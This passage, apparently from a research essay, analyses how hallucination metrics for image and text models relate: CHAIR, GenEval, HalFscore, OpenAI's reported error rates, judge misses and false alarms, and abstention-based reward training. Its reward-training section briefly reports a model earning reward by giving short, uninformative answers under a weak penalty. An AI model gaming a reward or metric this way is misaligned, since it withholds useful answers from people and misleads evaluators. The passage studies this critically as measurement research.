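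With these separate rates, the formula predicts a 60% chance of success for "three pink pigs" and 42% for "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". Qwen-Image actually scored 58% across all prompts with three elements and 40% across those with five. If the model never got an object wrong, its predicted chance on the longer prompt would rise only from 42% to 43%, whereas if it never got a number wrong, that chance would rise to 60%. A test that checked only objects would make the model look nearly perfect, although almost three-quarters of its images don't match their prompts.

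Comparing an old model with a new one closely reproduces the numerical pattern from RLAIF-V. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 33.7% of elements and 2.5% of prompts right, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, got 84.4% and 31.0% without expanded prompts. The share of wrong elements fell by 76%, but the share of failed prompts fell by only 29%. The gap arises because one score counts elements and the other counts whole prompts. A narrower choice of errors or a different judge can't explain it, since the element score covers every kind of error in the test and the same people judged the same images for both scores. The Poisson conversion accounts for most of the gap, because it turns the 29% reduction in failed prompts into an estimated 68% reduction in errors per prompt. The two models differ in much more than alignment training, so this comparison supports the arithmetic but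 is not evidence of what such training does.

Gemini's score on Soft-TIFA, an automatic version of the test, depends heavily on the final averaging step. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, estimates the probability that the image shows each element correctly. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities gives Gemini 82.8%, close to the human score for elements. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities, gives 44.6%. A single failure lowers the geometric mean sharply, but less than it lowers the score under the human rule for whole prompts. If nine elements are certain and the tenth has a probability of 1%, the image still scores 63%.

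### False claims and faulty responses in OpenAI's reports

The same relation applies to text, with claims in place of elements. OpenAI has published both rates for several of its models, usually in system cards, which report a model's safety tests. These figures compare a model with its predecessor, so the differences reflect everything that changed between the two, including alignment training.

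OpenAI did not report what share of the older model's responses contained an error, but the Poisson model can estimate it from GPT-5.4's reductions of 33% and 18%. If both models made the same number of claims per response, the share was about 79% for the older model and 65% for GPT-5.4. Such high rates are plausible for prompts that had already led to errors. But the estimate is sensitive to the number of claims. If GPT-5.4 made 10% more claims per response, the older model's share would be about 61%.

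The gap was wider for the next model, GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the discrepancy to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The arithmetic supports this, if "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer false claims. Without an increase in claims per response, about 98% of GPT-5.4's responses would have to contain an error for both figures to hold. If half of them did, GPT-5.5 would need to make about 24% more claims per response, and if 90% did, about 16% more. Taken literally, the phrase would imply an even larger fall in false claims, which would take a larger increase in claims to offset.

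The response-level rate can also fall faster than the claim-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of claims that were false was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for its predecessor o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. For the faster version without extended reasoning, the reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% and 44%.

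OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the rates needed to check these figures against the any-error formula. It reports the share of claims that are false and the number of correct claims per response, which together give the total number of claims per response. If each claim is false independently, the formula then gives the share of responses with at least one false claim.

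| Model | False claims | Claims per response | Responses with any false claim, predicted | Responses with a major error, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| *Change* | −65% | | −58% | −78% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, fast | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| *Change* | −26% | | −27% | −44% |

For the reasoning models, the predicted any-error rate falls less than the claim rate, as expected. For the fast models, the two rates fall about equally because GPT-5 also made fewer claims. Neither prediction is close to the reported response rate, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the response rate includes only major ones.

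By a rough Poisson conversion, major errors in the reasoning models fell from about 0.25 to 0.05 per response, or by 80%, while all false claims fell from 1.12 to 0.34, or by 70%. For the fast models, the reductions were 47% and 38%. Major errors therefore seem to have fallen faster than minor ones, provided they did not also become more concentrated in a few responses. The response-level rate counted a narrower range of errors, and it improved more. Because it also started low, at 22.0% for the reasoning models and 20.6% for the fast ones, it understated the progress only slightly.

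The definition of an error rate can change between two documents about the same model. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, with maximum reasoning effort and a search tool enabled. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 performed about as well as its predecessors or slightly better on the share of false claims and the share of responses with a major error. Readers therefore can't multiply the reductions from successive announcements to work out how far errors have fallen since GPT-5.

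With GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the claim rate with an even narrower metric. It again used conversations in which users had flagged an error, and measured both whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The any-error formula predicts this pattern when a response can avoid one known mistake and still contain others. The choice of conversations may also widen the gap, because if some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.5's own, GPT-5.5 would be more likely to repeat them than a new model with the same overall accuracy.

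## What benchmarks count as an error and who judges it

The calculations above treat each published error rate as correct. But a benchmark checks only some of the claims in a response, and its judge gets some of those checks wrong. Either limitation can make the same improvement look larger or smaller.

### How CHAIR finds an absent object

CHAIR, the object metric from 2018, needs no language model. Rohrbach and colleagues wrote a program that scores a caption in four steps.

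1. The program splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars, so that "dogs" becomes "dog".
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 types of object and ignores words that aren't on the list. "Player" counts as a person. In an example from *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), another study of object hallucination, "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all count as dogs. A special rule for compounds ensures that a hot dog doesn't.
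3. It lists the objects in the image, using both COCO's object labels and the captions that people wrote for the same image.
4. It counts every object that is on the caption's list but not on the image's list as a hallucination.

The third step uses both object labels and human-written captions because each is incomplete. COCO has a label for dining tables but none for coffee tables, so a correct mention of a coffee table could count as an error if the program relied on labels alone. People often leave objects out of their captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher and less accurate hallucination rates.

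To see what the procedure misses, suppose a photograph shows a man on a bench, one brown dog under the bench, and a bus with the sign "Harbor". A model writes: "Two black dogs sit on a bench next to a man with an umbrella. Behind them are a fountain and a bus marked 'Airport'." The caption makes six false claims.

| Claim in the caption | In the photograph | Result under CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| An umbrella | No umbrella | Error |
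| A fountain | No fountain | Ignored, because fountains are not among the 80 types |
| Two dogs | One dog | No error, because a dog is present |
| The dogs are black | Brown | Ignored |
| They sit on the bench | Under the bench | Ignored |
| The bus sign reads "Airport" | "Harbor" | Ignored |

The program extracts five objects (dog, bench, person, umbrella and bus) and finds that one, the umbrella, is absent, so the mention-level rate is 20%. If training removes only the umbrella, the rate falls to zero, although five of the six false claims remain.

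The kinds of error that CHAIR ignores are common. Yu and colleagues found that when people corrected model answers to create the training data for RLHF-V, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions, and the rest were miscellaneous. A model could get a perfect CHAIR score and still make almost 59% of these errors, or more if some of the objects were not on CHAIR's list.

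*Curing Semantic Drift* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing hallucinations, describes CHAIR as inadequate for detecting errors in objects' positions, relations and attributes. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that detect errors in captions, sorts hallucinations into seven types. CHAIR can find only two of them, misnamed objects and invented ones. For example, it would not flag a caption that says a man is riding a horse when he is standing next to it.

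Two tests can also both report CHAIR rates but count errors differently. The usual setup, which *R-CoV* (2026) follows, uses 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set. Object HalBench uses 300 and extracts the objects with a language model, which *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as more accurate. That paper reports both tests for LLaVA 1.5 7B. The response-level rates are similar, at 50.6% on the 500-image test and 47.4% on Object HalBench, but the mention-level rates are 13.9% and 25.6%. The images differ too, so the extraction method may not explain the whole difference.

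### Overlap between training and test images

Yu and colleagues drew some of RLAIF-V's training prompts from COCO, the source of Object HalBench's photographs, and others from VQAv2, a set of questions about COCO images. Object HalBench's photographs come from COCO's validation set, so the training may not have included the same pictures, but it did include similar scenes with the same types of object.

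Many models learn from COCO before preference training. One common training set contains 23,000 long descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from COCO's captions and object labels, the same two sources that CHAIR uses as its answer key. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) argue in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* that CHAIR therefore probably understates how often models hallucinate on other images.

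This overlap affects the rates both before and after preference training, so it doesn't necessarily inflate the reduction, but it does if training helps more with familiar scenes than with unfamiliar ones. In RLAIF-V, that would widen the gap between the two headline figures, because all of Object HalBench's images come from COCO but only 50 of MHumanEval's 146 items do. But overlap is unlikely to be the main cause of the similar gap in RLHF-V, because people found a reduction of only about 28% on that study's COCO descriptions, by the rough calculation in an earlier section.

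An early experiment suggests that unfamiliar combinations of objects can make captioning errors more common. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested captioning models on a version of COCO in which the test captions paired objects that never occurred together in the training captions. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 21.3% for another. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% for a third model, but that model relied on an object detector that had learned from the test images.

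Geigle and colleagues built a test that separates the effect of new images from that of new objects. They used 5,386 photographs from Objects365, which labels 365 types of object, including COCO's 80. They wrote one set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the 80 familiar types and another about the remaining 285. To score free descriptions, they replaced CHAIR's word list, which would have needed too many synonyms and exceptions to cover 365 types (a baby elephant, for example, must not count as a person), with a program that matches phrases to object types by similarity of meaning. They chose the program's thresholds to reproduce CHAIR's scores on COCO.

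Earlier studies had concluded, mostly from yes-or-no questions about COCO images, that training models to link phrases to regions of an image reduces hallucination. Using the new test, Geigle and colleagues found that this training had little or no effect.

A fair test of RLAIF-V's 80.7% would therefore use images from another collection, include types of object that rarely appear in the training prompts, and rely on a judge that played no part in training. RLAIF-V already meets the last condition, because its labeler scored neither of the two headline tests. Compagnoni and colleagues' study does not, because it used CHAIR itself to choose the preferred answers for training. To find out whether an improvement extends to other errors, researchers would have to leave a whole type of error out of training, for instance by giving feedback only on objects and then testing for errors in numbers.

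### Missed errors and false alarms

Broad metrics need a judge that can assess more than a list of objects, and the result depends on the information the judge has. GPT-4 judges responses on both MMHal-Bench and RefoMB without seeing the images. For MMHal-Bench, it has only a human answer and a short list of objects for each image, while for RefoMB it has image descriptions that average 706 words.

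Yu and colleagues collected answers from six models, sampled 100 pairs of answers from each benchmark, and asked people whether they agreed with GPT-4's verdict on each pair. People agreed with 85 verdicts on MMHal-Bench and 96 on RefoMB. RefoMB's longer descriptions probably helped, but the scoring also differs. MMHal-Bench scores each answer separately, which produced 34 ties, whereas RefoMB compares two answers directly and produced nine. Both agreement rates may be somewhat too high if people tended to accept a verdict they had already seen.

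Yu and colleagues decided against letting GPT-4V judge the images directly, because it often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were.

Agreement rates don't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The RLHF-V and RLAIF-V papers offer some evidence on this, because both report MMHal-Bench results for the same four models, scored by people in the first paper and by GPT-4 in the second.

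| Model | Faulty answers according to people | Faulty answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| RLHF-V | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4V | 31.3% | 28.1% |

GPT-4 found fewer faulty answers than people did for every model, which suggests that it missed errors that people noticed. The difference was 13 of 96 answers for Qwen-VL-Chat but only one for RLHF-V. People found the two models equally unreliable, whereas GPT-4 found a quarter fewer faulty answers from Qwen-VL-Chat than from RLHF-V. Some of the difference between GPT-4's counts and people's may be noise if the models produced new answers for the second study.

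Missed errors and false alarms have different effects on a measured reduction. Let e be the true share of faulty responses, m the share of faulty responses that the judge misses, and f the share of correct responses that it wrongly flags. The measured error rate is then

$$M = e(1-m) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose a judge catches every faulty response but also flags 10% of the correct ones. If training lowers the true error rate from 50% to 10%, a reduction of 80%, the measured rate falls from 55% to 19%, a reduction of 65%. If further training lowers the true rate from 10% to 2%, again a reduction of 80%, the measured rate falls from 19% to 11.8%, a reduction of only 38%. The measured rate can't fall below 10%, because the judge would flag that share of even a perfect model's responses.

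Missed errors alone don't create a floor under the measured error rate. If a judge misses 20% of faulty responses and raises no false alarms, a fall in the true error rate from 50% to 10% is measured as a fall from 40% to 8%, and both are reductions of 80%. The measured reduction becomes misleading only if the share of missed errors changes, for example because training removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the others.

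Broad metrics are more vulnerable to false alarms because they involve more checks. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, it will flag about 5% of correct responses with five claims and about 18% of those with 20.

False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the gap in RLAIF-V. If the annotators for MHumanEval wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers both before and after training, the true overall reduction was 40%, not 33.7%. The true reduction would match the 80.7% on Object HalBench only if they had wrongly flagged 39% of correct answers.

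### How GenEval understated progress

In image generation, for example, false alarms became more common over time. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced an automatic test with 553 prompts, such as "a photo of three apples". An object detector trained on COCO images looks for the requested objects, and a program counts them or compares their positions. To check colors, the program masks the background and passes the object to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

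Ghosh and colleagues checked these results against human judgments of 1,200 images. GenEval's judgments matched people's 83% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues also noted that the detector could make mistakes on simple drawings and overlapping objects of the same type, and that holes in an object could lead to the wrong color.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight models. Three people judged each image, producing 23,226 annotations. The table gives the share of images that matched their prompts. It excludes results from the expanded prompts that some models can use.

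| Image generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

For the two oldest models, GenEval's scores were within about three points of the human scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 17.7 points below the human score. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Bagel, while people ranked it above.

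GenEval's automatic scoring shows the failure rate falling from 55.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 24.6% for Gemini, a reduction of 55%. When people judged the results, the rate fell from 57.5% to 6.9%, a reduction of 88%. The narrow automatic metric therefore understated progress, whereas in RLHF-V the automatic test showed a much larger improvement in object errors than human judgments did.

Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for a fixed judge becoming less reliable as the images it assesses change. Even if GenEval caught every real failure among Gemini's images, it must also have rejected about 19% of the ones that people accepted. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it slightly overestimated the share of correct images, so it must have accepted more incorrect images than it rejected correct ones.

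*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026), which presents a system that checks and revises generated images, reports similar evidence. GPT-5.5 examined 227 of the system's images that GenEval had failed and accepted 190 of them (84%), including all 19 in the categories that only required one or two objects to be present. In one case, GenEval had failed an image of a backpack because the detector found no backpack.

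GenEval's false-alarm rate would be a share of all correct images, including those it passed, so the 84% doesn't measure that rate. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, and the audit didn't look for images that GenEval had wrongly accepted. Two rival systems with the same image generator scored 96% on GenEval, against 90% for EPIC, so the detector's false alarms don't cap every system's score at the same level. They may depend on what the images look like.

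EPIC's own checker, which uses a newer detector and several other tools, was also too strict. Mun and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,000 checks. When the checker accepted a requirement, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it accepted only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol considered met. That share was 85.1% for visible text, 51.0% for attributes and 36.7% for actions. With a judge like this, a metric that covered actions would have a much higher minimum error rate than one that covered only text.

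Replacing the detector with a model that answers questions about images doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of one such model, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, by asking each whether an image matched its whole prompt. Each agreed well with people about images from generators older than itself, and less well about images from newer ones. The decline was smaller when the model answered a separate question about each element of the prompt.

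Kamath and colleagues also warn against relying on commercial judges such as GPT-4o, because their providers can change or withdraw them. The same risk applies to Object HalBench, which relies on ChatGPT.

### Nearly solved tests

Even a perfect judge can't measure much progress once a test is too easy. In the GenEval audit, people scored the four best models between 94.8% and 96.7% with expanded prompts. Each score has a margin of error of almost two points because the test has 553 prompts, so it can barely rank these models. On GenEval 2, which has longer and more complex prompts, the same four models got between 22.3% and 35.8% of prompts fully right.

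Object HalBench has a similar problem with the best models. After RLAIF-V training, the 12B model's object error rate was 4.5%, or about 13 in 300 responses. Correcting four more responses would be a relative reduction of about 30%, and a few labeling mistakes could hide it. Researchers still use the test, as in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026).

RefoMB scores still had room to improve. When the 12B model chose among 16 of its own answers, its object error rate stayed the same, but its win rate for trustworthiness rose from 58.1% to 62.9% on RefoMB's 99 development tasks, and from 54.8% to 56.9% on the 261 tasks that Yu and colleagues set aside as a test.

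## Fewer errors because the model says less

A model can lower its error rate without learning anything if it makes fewer claims. It can write a shorter answer, replace a specific claim with a vaguer one ("in the 1950s" for "in 1953"), or decline to answer.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, help distinguish saying less from real progress. Precision is the share of a response's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the response states. If a photograph shows ten objects, and a description names five of them plus one that isn't there, the description has 83% precision and 50% recall. A mention-level error rate is 100% minus precision, so it doesn't measure recall.

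The effect of saying less on an error rate depends on which claims the model leaves out. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. Cutting a response from 20 claims to 10 lowers the chance that it contains an error from 64% to 40%, but the mention-level rate (the share of claims that are false) stays at 5%. Saying less lowers the mention-level rate only if the model drops claims that are less reliable than the ones it keeps.

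### When declining to answer is an improvement

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. After training, it gets 38 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 42. A narrow metric that counts only wrong answers improves by 67%, from 60 to 20, while a broad metric that counts every failure to answer correctly worsens slightly, from 60 to 62.

Whether the trained model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, training changes the total score from 40 − 60L to 38 − 20L, which is an improvement whenever L is greater than 0.05. The trained model is worse only if wrong answers are almost harmless, as in a quiz with no penalty for guessing. It also chose well which questions to decline, since declining 42 at random would have kept only about 23 of the 40 right answers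 instead of 38.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same kind of scoring to work out how confident a model should be before it answers. If it has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and declining earns 0, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing never lowers the score. Among ten influential evaluations, Kalai and colleagues found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

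Declining to answer also reduced errors without any training. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and declined if they judged that their two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge was the same in both conditions, but its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% (calculated from the published scores), and its right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

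### Training language models to decline

The table compares the example above with published results, in percent of questions. Some of the figures come from subtraction.

| Comparison | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 → 38 | 60 → 20 | 0 → 42 |
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 24 → 22 | 75 → 26 | 1 → 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 14.8 → 48.5 |
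| The same, with retrieved documents | 37.7 → 44.4 | 54.1 → 18.8 | 8.2 → 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward for right answers only | 32.1 → 36.7 | 53.1 → 63.3 | 14.8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 32.1 → 19.9 | 53.1 → 33.5 | 14.8 → 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary factuality reward | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 8.4 → 55.2 |

The second row comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) and closely matches the example, but it compares two different models, not one model before and after training.

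Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1. This reward favors declining when none of the answers to a question is right, but when one is, it earns more than declining, so the model learns to answer. On average over four sets of questions, wrong answers fell by 61%, while the share of questions without a right answer rose from 67.9% to 69.0%.

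When the model could also read retrieved documents, it gave more right answers after training, so declining explains only part of that improvement.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that treated declining to answer like a wrong answer. The model stopped declining, and it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. This version would rank above TruthRL on accuracy, although it gave three times as many wrong answers.

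R-Tuning, an older method, teaches a model by example to say "I don't know". Wei and colleagues applied it to questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model declined too often and lost more than a third of its right answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 6.4%, also a 61% reduction, but right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4% because the model declined 91.3% of the problems. With TruthRL, the model got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong on the same test.

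Developers can shift this balance by changing the reward for declining to answer. When Wei and colleagues raised this reward from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on their main test fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of the reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of right ones, particularly in larger models.

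The last row of the table comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). The reward was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between a response and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. Declining to answer therefore also earned 1. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model gave 62% fewer wrong answers.

To test whether the model's knowledge had changed, they also told it to give its best guess on every question. It got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after, so wrong answers fell almost entirely because the model declined to answer more often. But it declined selectively, so accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

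### Fewer false claims in long answers

A long answer gives the model more ways to avoid errors, because it can leave out individual claims or add safe ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with three parts to control this:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The variable w is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

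The next table shows average claims per answer for this method and for the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. For Llama, quality is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. For Qwen3, it is the score on AlpacaEval, a general chat test that compares answers with those of a fixed reference model and adjusts for length. The two quality scores are not comparable.

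| Model and reward | False claims | Correct claims | All claims | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 22.1 | 23.5 | 45.6 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 10.1 | 30.0 | 40.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 10.5 | 38.3 | 48.8 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 10.8 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 17.0 | 44.2 | 61.2 | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training (biographies) | 21.2 | 8.8 | 30.0 | 54.7% |
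| Binary factuality reward (biographies) | 5.0 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 53.9% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone encourages short answers, since it is much easier to state one fact correctly than fifty. In their published comparison, however, the precision-only model made more correct claims than before. The judge still preferred the original model's answers, because some of the added facts were irrelevant. When they asked one early model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Recall includes only relevant facts, so a count of correct claims does not measure it.

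With the relevance term, false claims fell by 51%, correct claims rose by 23%, and the judge slightly preferred the new answers, so the model did not reduce errors only by leaving things out.

Controlling for length during training did not protect quality either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. It made slightly more correct claims than the original model (25.7 per answer), but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

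The binary reward reduced errors almost entirely by making the model leave claims out. Qwen3's biographies lost 16.4 claims on average, and 16.2 of those were false. This is good for readers, and the chat score barely changed. But the result depended on a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model earned its reward by giving short, uninformative answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen3 for the share of its claims that were supported, its AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2%.

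### Length and coverage in image descriptions

Object tests can give similar scores to models that describe very different amounts. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V, which was trained on human corrections. Yet in Yu and colleagues' results on Object HalBench, GPT-4V made errors in 13.6% of responses and 7.3% of mentions, and RLHF-V in 12.2% and 7.5%. RLHF-V's response-level rate is slightly lower, but it isn't adjusted for how much less the model described.

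Preference training is only one possible reason for the difference between RLHF-V and GPT-4V. GPT-4V also received images at 7.6 times the resolution and had a stronger language model. Without a count for RLHF-V before its preference training, the comparison can't show whether the training made the model say less.

Besides matching the lengths of RLAIF-V's training pairs, Yu and colleagues adjusted the score that selects the best of several answers. The original score sums a value for every token, which can favor short answers. If the average token contributes −0.01, for example, a 100-token answer scores −1 and a 50-token answer scores −0.5, although they are equally good per token. Yu and colleagues therefore divided the sum by the number of tokens. In a test with 64 answers per prompt, this changed the selected answers from 7.7 words shorter than typical ones to 3.9 words longer.

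On Lee's 500 COCO photographs, the RLAIF-V model named fewer types of object than the original LLaVA 1.5 7B (an average of 2.2 against 3.2), even though its descriptions were slightly longer (93.4 words against 89.7). Its recall of the objects present was also lower, at 68.4% against 80.5%. A description can name fewer types without getting shorter because most object mentions repeat a type that the description has already named.

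Lee then measured how much of the improvement the original model could match just by stopping earlier. A model ends its answer by producing an end marker. Lee added a constant to the marker's score at every step, large enough to lower the original model's recall to the trained model's. The share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 14.4% to about 7.7%. The trained model's rate was 3.4%, so early stopping reproduced 61% of its improvement.

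The table gives this percentage for three preference-trained versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B. CHAIR-DPO uses the CHAIR metric to choose the preferred answers, and CSR uses the model's own scores, adjusted with CLIP.

| Model | COCO, equal recall | Second COCO set, equal recall | AMBER, equal recall | COCO, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 64% | 14% |
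| CSR | 86% | 74% | 103% | 22% |

A study that controlled only for length would miss most of this effect. The 103% means early stopping on AMBER did at least as well as training. RLAIF-V's percentage is low on AMBER because its coverage there fell by only 1.8 points.

Making the trained models write more brought back few of the missing objects. When Lee lowered the end marker's score, the three models recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall on COCO, and at least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. Fu and colleagues found that CHiP covered fewer objects on AMBER even though its answers were about as long as before. Reading the answers, they saw that the model tended to leave out objects and attributes that were hard to make out. Some other methods do shorten the text. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that changing parts of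 the network, without preference training, shortened descriptions from 61.1 to 29.6 words.

Lower coverage accounts for part of RLAIF-V's fall in object errors. In Lee's test, the mention-level rate fell by 76%, but by only about 56% when compared with the original model at equal recall. That is still well above the 33.7% reduction in overall hallucination, though the tests and units differ. The comparison also corrects only the object rate. If the model leaves out a dog it is unsure of, it also makes no claims about the dog's color or position, so saying less should lower the overall rate too. A full correction would require measuring both rates at equal coverage.

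HalFscore, a metric from *PerturboLLaVA* (2025), measures precision and recall for objects, attributes and relations together. It uses 1,000 photographs with very detailed human descriptions. GPT-4o turns both the human description and the model's into a network of concepts, such as a clock, a wall, and the relation "on" between them, and then matches the two networks. The final score combines precision P and recall R:

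$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This average is low if either precision or recall is low. A description with 90% precision and 10% recall scores only 18%, so a model can't score well by mentioning only a few obvious things.

| Model | Responses with an object error (CHAIR) | Precision | Recall | HalFscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.2% | 53.3% | 45.8% | 49.2% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 18.1% | 57.7% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
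| PerturboLLaVA, mildest version | 36.1% | 59.5% | 46.5% | 52.2% |
| PerturboLLaVA, strongest version | 32.3% | 59.7% | 46.1% | 52.0% |

PerturboLLaVA pairs each training image with misleading text so that the model learns to rely on the image. The strongest version, which gives no warning about the misleading text, produced descriptions 12% shorter than those from the mildest version. The strongest version also had a lower CHAIR rate, but its HalFscore was no better.

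For RLAIF-V, the gap is wider here than in its own paper. The response-level CHAIR rate fell by 67%, while the share of wrong concepts fell by 9%, from 46.7% to 42.3%. Recall rose slightly, so a loss of coverage can't explain this gap. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Lee's, because the photographs, range of concepts and method of generating text all differed.

Wrong objects alone fell from 28.1% to 25.9% of all concepts, a relative reduction of 8%. Since even object errors fell little on the broader test, most of the gap seems to come from how the tests find errors, as in the RLHF-V study. However, HalFscore may understate progress because it counts every concept missing from the human description as wrong, including true details that the annotators left out. Even Ovis1.6, the most precise of six newer models in the same study, reached only 61.5% precision.

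## What the feedback can check

Preference training changes a model only through which answer wins each comparison. If an error never affects which answer wins, the comparisons provide no signal for removing it, however often it occurs. If narrow metrics tend to count the errors that labelers recognize best, the limits of the feedback could cause much of the gap between narrow and broad metrics.

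### A model of the labeler

Suppose a labeler checks answers claim by claim, as in RLAIF-V, and the answer with fewer rejected claims wins. For claims of type i (about objects, positions, numbers and so on), let d_i be the probability that the labeler rejects a false claim, and f_i the probability that it rejects a true one. An answer with e_i false and t_i true claims of each type then has this expected number of rejections:

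$$E[R] = \sum_i (d_i e_i + f_i t_i)$$

Changing one true claim of type i into a false one raises the expected number of rejections by d_i − f_i, where d_i is the share of false claims of that type that the labeler rejects and f_i is the share of true ones. If the labeler rejects 90% of invented objects and 5% of real ones, replacing a real object with an invented one adds 0.85 expected rejections. If the labeler rejects 25% of wrong actions and 20% of right ones, replacing a right action with a wrong one adds only 0.05.

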